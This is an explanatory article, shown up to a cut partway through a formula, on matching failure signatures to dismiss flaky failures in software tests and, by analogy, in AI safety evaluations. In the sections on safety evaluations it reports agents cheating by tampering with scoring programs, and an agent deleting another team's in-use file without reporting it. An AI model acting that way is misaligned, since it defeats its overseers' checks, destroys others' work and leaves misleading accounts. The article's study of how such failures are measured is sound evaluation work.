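# Matching failure signatures instead of rerunning in AI safety evaluations

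## Flaky tests, safety evaluations and the argument for matching

Failure signature matching is a software testing technique for recognising false alarms. When a test fails, a program compares the error message, and the chain of function calls that led to it, with those of earlier failures that turned out to be false alarms. If the new failure resembles the old ones, the team ignores it without rerunning the test. Companies that build large language models have a similar problem when they run safety evaluations on new versions of a model. The results vary between attempts, and a bad result may come from the model or from a broken network connection. They might be able to use the same technique to decide which bad results to ignore. No published study appears to have tested it on safety evaluations, so the arguments for and against it have to rely on studies of ordinary software, measurements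 of how much evaluation results vary, and worked calculations.

### Automated tests and reruns

A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger one and checks the result against what the developers expect. Large projects have many tests; the open-source browser Chromium has about 200,000. Under a practice called continuous integration, a server builds the software and runs the tests whenever a developer submits a change, so that developers can find faults before the change enters the shared code. If a test passed yesterday and fails today, they suspect today's change. A fault that breaks something that used to work is called a regression.

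That reasoning holds only if the same code always gives the same result. Often it doesn't, because networks drop, machines run out of memory, or parallel tasks finish in an unusual order. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (Haben, Habchi and colleagues, 2023) describes a Chromium test which checks that printing an oversized graphic does not crash the browser. The test timed out after 31 seconds on its first run, then passed in 15 seconds on identical code. Chromium's developers attributed the problem to a huge memory request that occasionally crashed the graphics process.

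A flaky failure is a test failure that does not repeat consistently when the team reruns the test on the same version of the software. A flaky test is one that produces such failures, though it can also fail in ways that are not flaky. Suppose a test that logs in to a database fails on Monday because the server refuses the connection, then passes on a second attempt. That failure is flaky, so the test is too. On Tuesday the same test fails because a developer has broken the password check. This failure is not flaky, because it repeats until somebody repairs the code.

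Teams that overlook this distinction can discard many useful warnings. Haben and colleagues found that in Chromium, tests that were flaky at some point triggered more than a third of all regression faults. Ignoring every failure of a flaky test would have meant dismissing those faults along with the false alarms.

The distinction also affects how to read a figure from Google that researchers often repeat. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026), a study of the OpenStack family of projects, reports that flakiness caused 84% of the cases at Google in which a test went from passing to failing after a change had entered the shared code. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) reports that 84% of these transitions involved a flaky test. The second wording supports a weaker conclusion, since some of those flaky tests may have failed because of a real fault.

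The usual way to find out is to rerun the test on the same version and see whether the result repeats. Chromium's system reruns a failed test up to five times. If any attempt passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build go through. (A build is one run of the whole automated process for a given change.) Similarly, the developers of SAP HANA, a large commercial database, rerun a failed test three times and count one pass as success, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026).

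A pass after a failure proves that the result varies, but repeated failures don't prove that it is consistent, because the next attempt might have passed. If a test fails at random half the time, for reasons unrelated to the code change, there is a one in eight chance that three reruns after an initial failure will also fail, and the team will then look for a fault that does not exist. In *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, Ge and Zhang (2026) examined build records from 1,960 open-source Java projects and found 35,634 flaky builds. In 10,406 of these, nearly three in ten, the outcome did not change until the second rerun or later, so one rerun would have missed them. A few builds took as many as 20 reruns.

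Reruns delay results and use computing time. Ge and Zhang counted 52,610 builds that developers had chosen to rerun, and 67.73% of them changed their outcome. Developers tend to rerun builds they already suspect, so this percentage is not the share of false alarms among failures in general. The median wait for a final result was 2 hours, compared with 2 minutes for builds that ran once. That wait is measured from the start of the first attempt to the end of the last, so it includes any time before somebody requested a rerun. The reruns used more than 31.6 years of computing time in total. For Google, *A Qualitative Study* puts reruns of flaky tests at between 2% and 16% of the testing budget.

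However, flaky tests may cost more in developers' time than in machine time. *Cross-Project Flakiness* cites an industrial estimate that they take up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, compared with which the cost of reruns was negligible. In *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, Gruber and Fraser (2022) questioned 335 professional developers and testers, who worried less about computing costs than about losing trust in test results. People who see many false alarms stop reading new ones. A method that picked out false alarms immediately and reliably would therefore be worth having even where computing is cheap.

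### A safety evaluation from start to finish

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from what the model is able to do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards should accompany it, and what the next round of safety training should work on. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of these evaluations. A mistake about which failures to count can therefore affect a decision about release.

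An evaluation consists of items, each a single prompt or task. The journalist Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an item from a current evaluation in which a model is told to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. The model works as an agent, meaning it can act through software tools over many steps. A program called the harness gives the model the task, executes its commands, returns the results and records what happens. A run is one attempt by a model at one item. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls items "tasks" and runs "trials" but describes much the same arrangement.

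In one run of the build-cache item, the agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The harness keeps a transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and outputs. A grader then decides whether the run passed. The grader may be a person, a second language model that checks the transcript against written criteria, or a program, which in this case could check whether the other team's file still exists. The score for the whole evaluation is usually a proportion, such as the share of runs that failed.

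The build-cache item is part of a test of cheating in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Cheating here means finishing an ordinary task by a shortcut that defeats its purpose, such as tampering with the scoring program. Each model's published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of the 20 models, at 62.8%.

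These percentages are estimates from a limited number of runs, since Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios can also hide very different patterns. A score of 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from one that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first model has a specific defect that would reappear on the first rerun, while the second model would pass most reruns.

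The failure rate is the probability that a run ends in such behaviour, for one item or a set of items. Because a model's outputs are random draws, the observed share of failures varies between batches of runs even when the failure rate is constant. This variation is called sampling noise. A safety regression is a rise in the rate of unsafe behaviour from one model version to the next. Anthropic recommends regression evaluations that a model should pass nearly every time, so that a drop in the score is a sign that something has broken. A team running one of these will typically see a few failures among many passes and has to decide whether they are noise.

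Some failures have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. If the simulated machine in the build-cache task crashes halfway through, the grader finds that the agent has freed no space and filed no report, and it records a failure. This is a harness failure, meaning a run spoiled by the harness, the network or the machine. A model failure is a run in which the model did what the evaluation counts as a failure, as when the agent deleted the other team's file. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the harness also affects what a model manages to do. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. A model may finish a long task with this harness that it never completes with a simpler one.

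### The argument for matching

A failure signature is the part of a failure's record that a program keeps for comparison. In ordinary software, it might be the error message and the stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the error occurred, with variable details such as network addresses removed. The signature store holds the signatures of past failures, with a count for each. To apply this to evaluations, a team would take signatures from transcripts and the harness's error records, and would use the model version in place of the code version.

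Suppose a new model version fails 40 of 500 runs, and the team's rule is to rerun each failed item three times, for 120 further runs. Thirty of the failures match signatures in the store. If the team dismisses those 30 without rerunning them, it saves 90 runs and has only ten failures left to check. The reported failure rate also falls from 8% to about 2%. The lower figure is much more accurate if a faulty network spoiled all 30 runs. But if the model misbehaved in all 30, the team has removed three quarters of the unsafe behaviour from its results. Each of those 30 would then be a false dismissal, which is a failure with a real cause that a team labels flaky and ignores.

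The case for dismissing the matched failures depends on four premises.

1. Failures with the same cause recur with the same signature. A server that refuses connections will produce the same error text each time, once the program has masked the addresses. In an evaluation the counterpart might be a tool that times out and leaves the same trace in every transcript, or a model that goes wrong in the same recognisable way.

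2. Real faults do not produce those signatures. An, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching*, who tried the method on SAP HANA, began from the hypothesis that flaky failures have symptoms distinct from those of other failures. For an evaluation, the premise means that a model which has become less safe will fail in ways that the store does not already contain.

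3. A failure that does not repeat is no evidence about the version under test. When identical code fails once and then passes, engineers commonly look for the cause in the network or the machine and clear the code change of blame. Applied to a model, the premise would class one deletion of another team's file, followed by three clean runs, as a false alarm.

4. The signature store stays valid when the version changes. The team fills the store from versions that it has already tested and uses it to judge one that it has not. Between two versions of a program, a developer may have edited a handful of files. Between two versions of a model, further training may have altered behaviour on any item.

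If all four hold, the team can dismiss a matched failure without a rerun.

If signatures did not recur, the method would merely be useless, because nothing would match and the team would go on rerunning everything as before. An error in any of the other three premises can lead to false dismissals. A team that reruns failed items and disregards those that pass the second time already relies on one of these, the premise that an unrepeated failure is no evidence. But rerunning gives that team another observation of the new version, while a team that relies on a match has only its observations of earlier versions.

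## How a failure signature is built and matched

The first premise, that failures with the same cause recur with the same signature, is easiest to check in ordinary software, because its failures usually leave error messages that a program can compare. An and colleagues checked it on SAP HANA, which has about a million test cases. Each change must pass a round of what SAP calls pre-submit testing before it enters the shared code, and the main branch goes through about 80 rounds a day. In the first half of 2022, 87% of the failures in the rounds they studied were flaky. Reruns took up 10% of the testing time on average, and 67% in the worst case.

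Matching failure signatures depends on failures repeating with nearly the same text. One test from that period failed in 54 rounds. In 52 of them it could not connect to a database, and the failure text differed only in the network addresses.

### From error text to signature

Most failing tests at SAP HANA leave a stack trace and an error message. Each entry in the trace gives a file, a line number, a function and the line of code that was running. The trace for the failed connection starts with a general function that runs every test and ends with the function that tried to open the connection. The table shows what An and colleagues' program does with the main parts of the record.

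| Raw record | Stored signature |
|---|---|
| `NewDbTestCase.py line 937, in run` | (removed) |
| `testCrossDBAtrMultiDB.py line 303, in setUp` | (removed) |
| `testCrossDBQuery.py line 1359, in setUp` | `testCrossDBQuery.py,setUp` |
| `connectionManager.py line 629, in createConnection` | `connectionManager.py,createConnection` |
| three further calls, with line numbers | the same three calls, without line numbers |
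| `System call 'connect' failed, rc=111:Connection refused` | `System call 'connect' failed, rc=#:Connection refused` |
| `1.2.3.3:30024 -> 1.2.3.3:31144` | `#.#.#.#:# -> #.#.#.#:#` |

The program keeps only the file and function names from the stack trace. It drops line numbers because an unrelated edit higher up in the file changes them, which could make two failures with the same cause look different. It also drops the calls that start the test, because these differ between groups of tests. Tests from different groups can then produce the same signature if they reach the same problem through the same sequence of calls.

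The program replaces every number in the error message with a # sign. This hides network addresses, dates and memory addresses, which vary from one failure to the next. It then joins the shortened trace and the masked message into a single text, which is the signature.

A second failure of the same test recorded the address 1.2.3.4:29616 where the first had 1.2.3.3:30024. After masking, the two records are identical. The same signature matched 1,522 failures from 120 test cases over 56 rounds of testing. Across the whole dataset, these two operations reduced the number of distinct signatures from 102,529 to 16,345.

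The test also failed once for a reason that did repeat on reruns. That time it connected to the database but failed while executing a command, with a message about a table that was not locked. Neither the trace nor the message resembles that of the connection failure, so this failure would not have matched.

Masking numbers does not help when the variable part of a message is a word. Ge and Zhang, who sorted flaky failures from open-source Java projects into 15 categories, found messages about failures to download `starwhale/starwhale` and `helm/helm`. They wrote a pattern by hand that accepts any name in that position. An and colleagues' program would store two signatures and need separate evidence that each can be flaky.

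Ge and Zhang also found network failures whose messages had almost no words in common. One message was about a remote host ending the handshake, the exchange that opens a secure connection, and another was about an unreachable network. Ge and Zhang put both in the same category because they understood what the messages meant. A program that compares text exactly cannot do that, so the premise holds for it only where the same cause also produces nearly the same words.

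Removing more detail produces more matches, but it can make unrelated failures look alike. Suppose one test expects the number 3 and gets 4, while another expects a web server to return code 200 and gets 500. After masking, both messages could read `AssertionError: # != #`. An and colleagues showed SAP's developers a selection of signatures that had each occurred more than 20 times. The developers found some useful for tracing a cause, particularly those that named a specific file or type of error. They found others too general, including the masked assertion error.

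### When the system reruns a test

SAP runs its test cases in groups called test suites, and a single suite may contain several failing cases. The program makes a signature for each failing case and looks up its count in the signature store. If *F*(*s*) is the count for signature *s*, the program labels the suite's failure flaky, without a rerun, when

*F*(*s*) ≥ *T* for every signature *s* in the failed suite.

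The team chooses the threshold *T*. If any signature falls short of it, the system reruns the whole suite *K* times (three at SAP). If all the reruns fail, the system labels the failure non-flaky and leaves the store unchanged. If at least one rerun passes, the failure is flaky, and the system adds one to the count of each signature involved.

Suppose *T* is 1 and the store is empty. On Monday, a suite fails with the connection signature. Its count is zero, so the system reruns the suite. The rerun passes, and the count rises to one. On Tuesday, the same signature appears and the system dismisses the failure immediately. On Wednesday, it appears again, but another test in the suite fails with an unfamiliar message. The system reruns the suite because it can dismiss a suite's failure only when every failed test has a familiar signature.

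*T* is therefore the number of flaky failures that the system must confirm by rerunning before it relies on a signature. After that, it gathers little more evidence because a match does not add to the count. The count rises only if the signature appears alongside an unfamiliar one and the suite then passes a rerun. The algorithm also never lowers a count or deletes a signature. If a message once caused by an overloaded server is later caused by a fault in the code, the system will keep dismissing it.

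A high threshold protects less than it may appear to, because the system counts affected suites rather than separate incidents. SAP runs its suites in parallel, and An and colleagues updated the store only after each round finished. If a database outage broke six suites in one round and all six passed when rerun, the signature's count would go from zero to six at once. That would meet the strictest threshold in their study, even though the team had seen the problem only once.

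A second setting, *W*, keeps vague messages out of the store. The program saves a signature only if the error message contains at least *W* distinct words made up entirely of letters. The masked assertion error has at most one such word, so a *W* of 2 would exclude it. Its count would stay at zero, and every suite that produced it would go through the usual reruns. The connection message has at least five such words, so it would pass.

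The store contains only signatures of flaky failures. A second store for real faults would let the system report those faults immediately, but it would also contain some flaky failures, because failed reruns cannot rule out a later pass.

An and colleagues chose exact matching over a similarity measure because it is faster. Looking up an exact text takes about the same time however large the store is, while a similarity measure would require comparing each new signature with all the old ones. But with exact matching, a single unmasked difference prevents a match.

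The method reduces the number of reruns but cannot eliminate them, because the counts come from reruns. A company using it for safety evaluations would presumably also start with an empty store and have to rerun failures until the common harness errors had built up a count. It would have to do some of this again whenever a change to the harness altered the error messages.

### How well it worked on SAP HANA

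An and colleagues tested the method by simulation. Starting with an empty store, they worked in order through the records of 4,576 rounds of pre-submit testing. The records covered January to June 2022 and were all for one combination of compiler and platform. SAP had already rerun each failure three times, so they could compare the program's decisions with the rerun results.

Precision is the share of the failures labelled flaky that were flaky, and recall is the share of all flaky failures that the program recognised. With both *T* and *W* set to 1, precision was 96% and recall was 76%. Most failures at SAP are flaky, so even a program that called every failure in the sample flaky would have had a precision of 75%.

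| *T* | *W* | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96.0% | 75.8% |
| 6 | 1 | 97.3% | 56.7% |
| 1 | 6 | 96.4% | 56.8% |
| 6 | 6 | 98.1% | 42.3% |

Making the matching stricter by raising *T* from 1 to 6 increased precision by 1.3 percentage points but reduced recall by 19 points. Rewriting traces and messages raised recall at the loosest setting from 50% to 76%, and lowered precision by an average of only 0.2 points across all settings.

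The recall figure is also the best evidence for the first premise. At the loosest setting, the program misses a flaky failure only if the store lacks at least one of its signatures. So about three quarters of the flaky failures in the sample contained only messages the system had already stored. The figure depends on the period, since the store was empty in January and a problem that occurs only once can never match. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024), a study of Java projects, raises the separate difficulty that flaky failures may also resemble real ones.

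Of the 58,927 SAP test suites that failed during those six months, An and colleagues could use 13,168, or 22.3%, in their sample. Another 43,813 failed outside any test case, for example because the suite crashed during setup or cleanup or timed out, and SAP does not keep the error messages from such failures for long. The researchers excluded the remaining 1,946 because their messages were uninformative. One contained only a notice that a unit test had failed and that the log preview was not supported.

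If none of the excluded failures could have matched, the program would have recognised about 15% of all flaky failures in the period. This estimate, calculated from the published totals, is pessimistic, because An and colleagues argue that the method would work on failures outside the test cases if the suites produced usable messages.

Timeouts may be hard to include because the system may stop a suite that runs out of time before it can report what it was doing. *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026) examined 559 reports of flaky tests that SAP HANA's developers had since fixed. Timeouts were the second most common cause (16%), after problems with the timing of parallel tasks (23%).

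Sources differ on how much the method saves. In the 2023 preprint, An and colleagues reported savings of 62% of the machine time spent on reruns and 58% of the test executions. The text of the version published in 2024 swaps these figures, although one of its charts still matches the preprint. COINSE's *Flaky Symptoms at ICSME 2024* (2024), an announcement by the research group that developed the method with SAP, gives 58% for machine time, as the published text does. The precision and recall figures imply that about 59% of the usable failures matched, which is consistent with either version.

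Reruns of the usable failures took 78 hours of machine time a day, so the method would have saved between 45 and 48 hours a day. But if SAP reran every failed suite three times, including those outside the sample, matching would have avoided only 13% or 14% of all reruns.

These savings are hypothetical, because the study replayed old records and did not change how SAP tested its software. In 2024, COINSE reported that SAP was working to add the method to its testing system. Two years later, Berndt and colleagues described a system in which a failing test still triggers three reruns. Their study does not discuss signature matching, so it does not show whether SAP has introduced the method for some failures.

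### Signatures written by hand

A team can also write its signatures by hand. This takes more work than collecting them automatically, but whoever writes one has usually investigated the failure. The developers of OpenStack, open-source software for running cloud services, did this for years with a tool called elastic-recheck.

Before elastic-recheck, OpenStack developers who suspected a false alarm had to search a list of known bugs, then request a rerun with a comment naming the bug they thought responsible. According to Joseph's *Openstack Elastic-recheck*, Clark Boylan and Sean Dague proposed an automated replacement in 2012, and other contributors turned Dague's sample code into elastic-recheck in September 2013. The project already stored its test job logs in a searchable database. For each known bug, somebody wrote a query to find its traces in those logs.

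In one of Joseph's examples, tests time out while logging in to a remote machine over SSH, a standard protocol for remote login. The query searches a job's console log for two phrases, `SSHTimeout: Connection to the` and `via SSH timed out.`, and excludes one type of job by name. The developer saves the query in a file named after the bug's number. When a later job fails and its log matches, the tool comments on the proposed change to tell its author which bug probably caused the failure.

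Elastic-recheck offered an explanation for a failure and left the failure on the record. Unlike the program at SAP, it did not decide whether to rerun anything. According to OpenStack's *Replace elastic-recheck section with OpenSearch*, the tool's website graphed each signature's matches over the past ten days and counted the failures that matched nothing on a separate page. A developer could see from the graph that a familiar problem had become more frequent. By contrast, An and colleagues' method treats a signature that has passed the threshold the same way whether it appears once a month or a hundred times a day.

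The guide to OpenStack's *elastic-recheck* recommends searching for a message as close as possible to the root cause, rather than a symptom that appears later in the console. To check whether a query is specific enough, it suggests running the query on the logs of jobs that passed. If more than about 10% of the matches come from successful jobs, the query is probably too broad. The same check would be possible in a safety evaluation, since a warning that appears in many transcripts of passing runs is unlikely to have caused the failures.

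In *Add query for nova create_image race bug 1334345*, Riedemann describes an error that had this problem. In one group of tests, around 80% of the matches came from jobs that had passed, but in the unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, every match came from a failed job. Riedemann also restricted the query to the gate, the last set of tests before a change enters the shared code. A change still under review might have introduced a new fault with the same error message, and the tool would have wrongly attributed it to the old bug.

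Some error messages are useless as signatures. In June 2014, Matthew Treinish, an OpenStack contributor, was writing a query for an intermittent fault in a group of SSH timeout tests. The only error it produced was `False != True`, which Python's testing tools can report when any condition a test expects to be true is false. Treinish judged the message too general to identify the bug and used the name of the test instead.

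A test's name narrows the search but doesn't show why the test failed. If somebody later broke the code the test checks, a query based only on the name would match that failure too. Another remedy in the guide for messages like this is to change the program so that it fails with a more explicit error.

Even a good query can miss failures it was written to find. Gordon (2014), in *Add fingerprint for bug 1282876*, wrote one for an infrastructure problem that could appear in several ways, and accepted that it would catch only some of them. Harbott (2018), in *Update query for bug 1298006*, had to rewrite a query after the test scripts began checking the network before using it. A lost connection now stopped the job at the new check and produced a different message, so the old signature no longer matched even though the cause was the same.

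This upkeep depended on willing maintainers. In the mailing-list discussion *elastic-recheck maintenance takeover*, Mooney (2020) asked whether the tool needed maintenance or just more queries. Boylan replied that it needed both, and that more than half of the failures in OpenStack's gate had no matching query. Boylan still preferred the tool to the old practice of asking developers to name the bug, because they had constantly picked the wrong one. Mooney thought the change had a disadvantage, because people now often requested a rerun without looking at why the job had failed.

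The service ended in April 2022, when the log system it relied on shut down. OpenStack's *Using Elastic Recheck* says a replacement is in progress but not yet available for general use, and tells developers to read the logs before asking for a rerun.

More recently, Aïdasso, Bordeleau and Tizghadam (2025), in *On the Diagnosis of Flaky Job Failures*, collected six and a half years of job records from 80 software projects at TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company. A job is a single automated step, such as compiling a program or installing it on a server. A quarter of the failed jobs were flaky, and 5,256 of the flaky ones still had their logs.

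The researchers read a random sample of 358 logs. Whenever they found a new kind of failure, they named it and wrote a search pattern to find others like it. They had to research some messages to understand them. For instance, `exit code 137` meant that a container (an isolated environment for running software) had exceeded its memory limit. After merging similar groups and discussing the names with TELUS's engineers, they had 51 rules for 46 categories. The five largest categories accounted for about 40% of the failures the rules could label.

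The largest category, at 15%, was misconfigured environment variables, which are settings, such as a server's address, that a program reads from the system it runs on. TELUS does not keep these settings under version control with the code, so a developer can correct one and rerun the job on the same version of the code. The job then passes, and the earlier failure counts as flaky even though it had a definite cause. Safety evaluations could have the same problem if a team recorded the model version but not the harness settings.

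Other categories appeared or disappeared over time. The second most common, a failure to connect to the program that manages containers, did not occur after February 2022. Failures in deploying one type of network gateway appeared only in the later records. Aïdasso and colleagues suggest that changes to the testing system in early 2022 solved some problems and created others, though the timing is uncertain because many logs from that period were lost. OpenStack's developers handled this turnover by routinely deleting queries that had stopped matching once the bug was closed.

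*FlakeRanker* (Aïdasso, 2025) provides the rules as a program that other teams can run on their own records. The program labels each flaky failure, then ranks the categories by how recently and how often they occurred and how much machine time and delay they caused. The ranking helps a team decide which problems to fix first. For TELUS, the researchers picked out 14 categories and left out the container connection failures because they had stopped.

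On a second sample of 358 logs, the rules categorized 82% of the failures, and 99% of those assignments were correct. The researchers then revised the rules using the same sample, which raised the share categorized to 91%. On the full set, the rules categorized 4,511 failures, or 86%. These figures measure something different from the precision and recall at SAP. Every failure in the TELUS study had already passed on a rerun, so the rules could put a failure in the wrong category but could not mistake a real fault for a flaky one.

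## When a match hides a real fault

The TELUS study could not test the second premise of the argument for matching, that real faults do not produce the signatures in the store. To test it, researchers need many flaky failures and many real ones from the same tests, because otherwise a program can score well just by learning which tests are flaky.

### Planted faults in flaky tests

Alshammari and colleagues built such a collection for *230,439 Test Failures Later*. Their flaky failures came from an earlier experiment that ran the tests of 26 open-source Java projects 10,000 times. The real failures came from mutation testing, in which a tool makes a small change to the program, such as reversing a comparison, and runs the tests to see which fail. They kept a failure only if it recurred consistently in 20 reruns on the altered program. This gave them 80,530 flaky failures and 149,909 failures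 from planted faults, all from the same 498 tests in 22 projects.

Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for the mistakes programmers make. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), the standard tools may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical errors and too few faults in algorithms or data structures.

The signatures were similar to those at SAP but less detailed. Alshammari and colleagues kept the exception type (Java's name for the kind of error) and the stack trace without line numbers. They discarded the rest of the error message, whereas An and colleagues had masked only its numbers. They then compared each failure with the others from the same test.

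Flaky failures were very repetitive. All but 123 of them matched another flaky failure of the same test, and 90 of those 123 came from tests that had failed only once. On average, a test had fewer than two distinct flaky signatures.

Some of this repetition comes from tests that fail together. In the Apache Ambari project, 47 of the 51 flaky tests always failed at the same time and with the same trace, probably for a single reason. *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) reports that 75% of flaky tests fail in clusters, which average 13.5 tests each. Thousands of matches may therefore come from only a few problems, and percentages based on them are less certain than the large totals make them seem.

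The premise that real faults look different had less support. Of the failures from planted faults, 8,587 (5.7%) had the same signature as a flaky failure of the same test. Matching would not have labeled the other 94% as flaky. Across all 22 projects combined, matching had a precision of 81% and a recall of 46%. Precision was at least 95% in 11 projects (according to the study's table, though its text says ten) and at or near zero in five.

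The study's counting method makes the zeros look worse than they are. It counted a flaky failure as recognised only if it matched another flaky failure and did not match any failure from a planted fault. In Apache Commons Exec, all 33 flaky failures had the same signature, and two of the 59 failures from planted faults shared it. Those two matches disqualified all 33 flaky failures, so the project's precision was 0%. The rule at SAP compares failures only with known flaky signatures. With this signature in the store, it would have dismissed all 35 failures, 33 of them flaky, for a precision of 94%.

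The same calculation for all 22 projects gives a precision of about 90% and a recall of almost 100%, if the store already contains the other flaky failures. But the 8,587 false dismissals remain, and they are spread so unevenly across projects that a team could not have guessed its own rate from the average. Matching would have dismissed five of the 11,045 failures from planted faults in Apache Ambari, but 943 of 2,306 in Undertow, a web server.

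### Why some errors are easier to separate

Much of the difference between projects comes from the kinds of error their tests produce. Java raises an `UnknownHostException` when a program cannot find the network address for a name. The collection contains 9,054 such flaky failures, and matching recognised all but two of them without dismissing any failure caused by a planted fault. A mistake in list-sorting code, for example, is unlikely to stop a machine from looking up an address.

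Java raises an `AssertionError` when a test checks a value and finds the wrong one. Suppose a test adds three records to a database and then checks that it contains three. If the database is slow, the test may find only two. If a developer has broken the code that saves the last record, the test will also find two and fail at the same check with the same stack trace. Of the 19,727 assertion errors that came from planted faults, 4,376 (22%) matched a flaky failure. Without the stack traces, 67% would have matched, so the traces helped to distinguish one check from another.

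Even a specific error can mislead a team that takes its signatures from elsewhere. In three of the projects, `UnknownHostException` occurred only in failures from planted faults. Aïdasso and colleagues add that an apparent name-lookup problem may hide a deeper infrastructure fault. A rerun might pass, but somebody would still have to repair the system.

The record often does not contain the cause. In *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026) collected 86 flaky tests that operate a whole web application as a user would. One researcher read each test's code and logs and could identify a cause for only 36 (42%). The most common cause was an unstable network or external service. For the other 50 tests, the researcher would have needed more evidence from the run.

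Safety evaluations have the same problem when the grader records only a verdict. In the build-cache item, a grader that checked only whether the other team's file still existed would record the same failure whether the agent deleted the file or the simulated disk lost it. A signature made from that verdict would be as ambiguous as an assertion error, though the transcript might contain the command that deleted the file.

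### Giving more weight to unusual words

Alshammari and colleagues got their best results from a method called TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Exact matching treats every part of a signature as equally important. TF-IDF gives each word in a failure record a weight:

weight = (occurrences of the word in this record ÷ words in this record) × log(number of records ÷ number of records containing the word)

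A word's weight is high if it appears in only a few records and zero if it appears in all of them, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. Two failures can then closely resemble each other without having identical text.

This method had 98% precision and 99% recall across the 21 projects with at least ten flaky failures. It wrongly dismissed 1,437 failures from planted faults, or about 1%. The table compares its false dismissals with those from exact matching in some of the projects.

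| Project | Failures from planted faults | False dismissals, exact matching | False dismissals, TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Ambari | 11,045 | 5 | 6 |
| Hector | 3,603 | 12 | 12 |
| Java-WebSocket | 1,116 | 531 | 437 |
| Activiti | 44,937 | 2,272 | 67 |
| Apache HttpCore | 8,021 | 2,096 | 17 |

In some projects, the improvement comes only from how the study counted. For Hector, recall rose from 21% to 100%, but TF-IDF dismissed the same number of failures from planted faults as before. The strict rule had disqualified most of Hector's flaky failures because a few planted faults shared their signature.

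In HttpCore and Activiti, however, TF-IDF made far fewer mistakes. Alshammari and colleagues think this may be because they left the line numbers in the traces for it. Line numbers can distinguish two checks in the same test that would otherwise produce the same signature. But all the failures came from a single version of each project, so a given line number always referred to the same statement. In a project whose code changes constantly, such as SAP HANA, line numbers might prevent as many correct matches as incorrect ones.

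Python programmers can already try both methods. The documentation for pytest-flakefighters' *pytest_flakefighters.flakefighters.traceback_matching* describes an add-on for the popular testing tool pytest that labels a failure flaky if its trace matches that of an earlier flaky failure. Like SAP's rule, this one does not check whether a real fault has ever produced the same trace. The add-on also keeps line and column numbers, which has the same drawback.

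### Why high precision can hide missed faults

A team that ignores matched failures needs to know what share of real faults it will miss. Precision does not measure this, because when nearly all failures are flaky, precision will be high even for a program that cannot recognise a real fault.

Haben and colleagues found an extreme case of this in Chromium. Their program used the words in a test's source code to predict whether the test was flaky. They trained it on the first 8,000 of 10,000 consecutive builds and tested it on failures from the last 2,000. The program did not use error messages or stack traces, so the study did not test signature matching, but the problem with precision is the same.

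The program had a precision of 99.2% and a recall of 98.9%, but it labelled 1,768 of the 2,320 failures caused by real faults (76.2%) as flaky. The other 217,503 failures in the test data, 98.9% of the total, were flaky, so a program that called every failure flaky would have had a precision of 98.9% while missing every fault.

Of the 1,768 missed faults, 1,305 came from tests with no record of flakiness in the training data. The other 463 came from tests that were correctly predicted to be flaky but had failed this time because of a real fault.

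Haben and colleagues then trained the program on individual failures instead of tests. The share of real faults that it labelled flaky fell to 20.3%. Recall also fell, to 91.3%, so developers would have had to investigate about 18,900 flaky failures, up from 2,435.

Haben and colleagues next added information about how long each run took and how often the test had recently been flaky. This reduced the false alarms to about 2,800 but raised the share of missed faults to 42.3%. They considered the change an improvement because it raised their overall score, the Matthews correlation coefficient, from 0.25 to 0.42, where 1 means perfect predictions and about 0 means random guesses. A team mainly worried about missing faults would have preferred the version with the lower score. The researchers did not consider any version good enough for Chromium to use.

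An earlier study of the same browser had much better results. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2021), in *Discerning Legitimate Failures From False Alerts*, trained a program on stack traces, crash logs and other details of each failure. It would have dismissed only 6% of the real failures on Linux and 7% on Windows. The most useful detail was how long the run took, with a median on Linux of 0.41 seconds for false alarms and 1.09 seconds for real failures. This suggests that a signature could usefully include more than the error text.

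But the 2021 figures are probably too optimistic. The researchers split their data at random, so the program could train on some failures from a given fault and be tested on nearly identical ones. In their 2023 study, they warned that random splitting leads to large overestimates of performance. Gültekin and colleagues found a similar effect in programs that predict flakiness from test code. One program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.746 to 0.035 when the test data came from projects it had not trained on.

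The 2021 study also left out real failures in tests that had recently been flaky, on the grounds that reruns had probably mislabelled them. These made up only 0.13% of the data, but there were at least 1,200 of them, compared with the 1,769 real failures that remained. In the 2023 study, 45% of the tests that revealed faults had been flaky at some point in the previous 35 builds. The 2021 study may therefore have excluded many of the real faults that are hardest to recognise.

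### How many real faults would SAP have dismissed?

At An and colleagues' loosest setting, the program dismissed about 9% of the non-flaky failures. They did not report this share, but it follows from the precision of 96% and recall of 75.8%. The sample contained 9,857 flaky failures and 3,311 that had failed every rerun. At that recall, the program recognised about 7,470 of the flaky ones. These were 96% of everything it dismissed, so it dismissed about 7,780 failures in total, of which roughly 310 were not flaky.

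In general, for *F* flaky and *N* non-flaky failures, with precision *P* and recall *R*,

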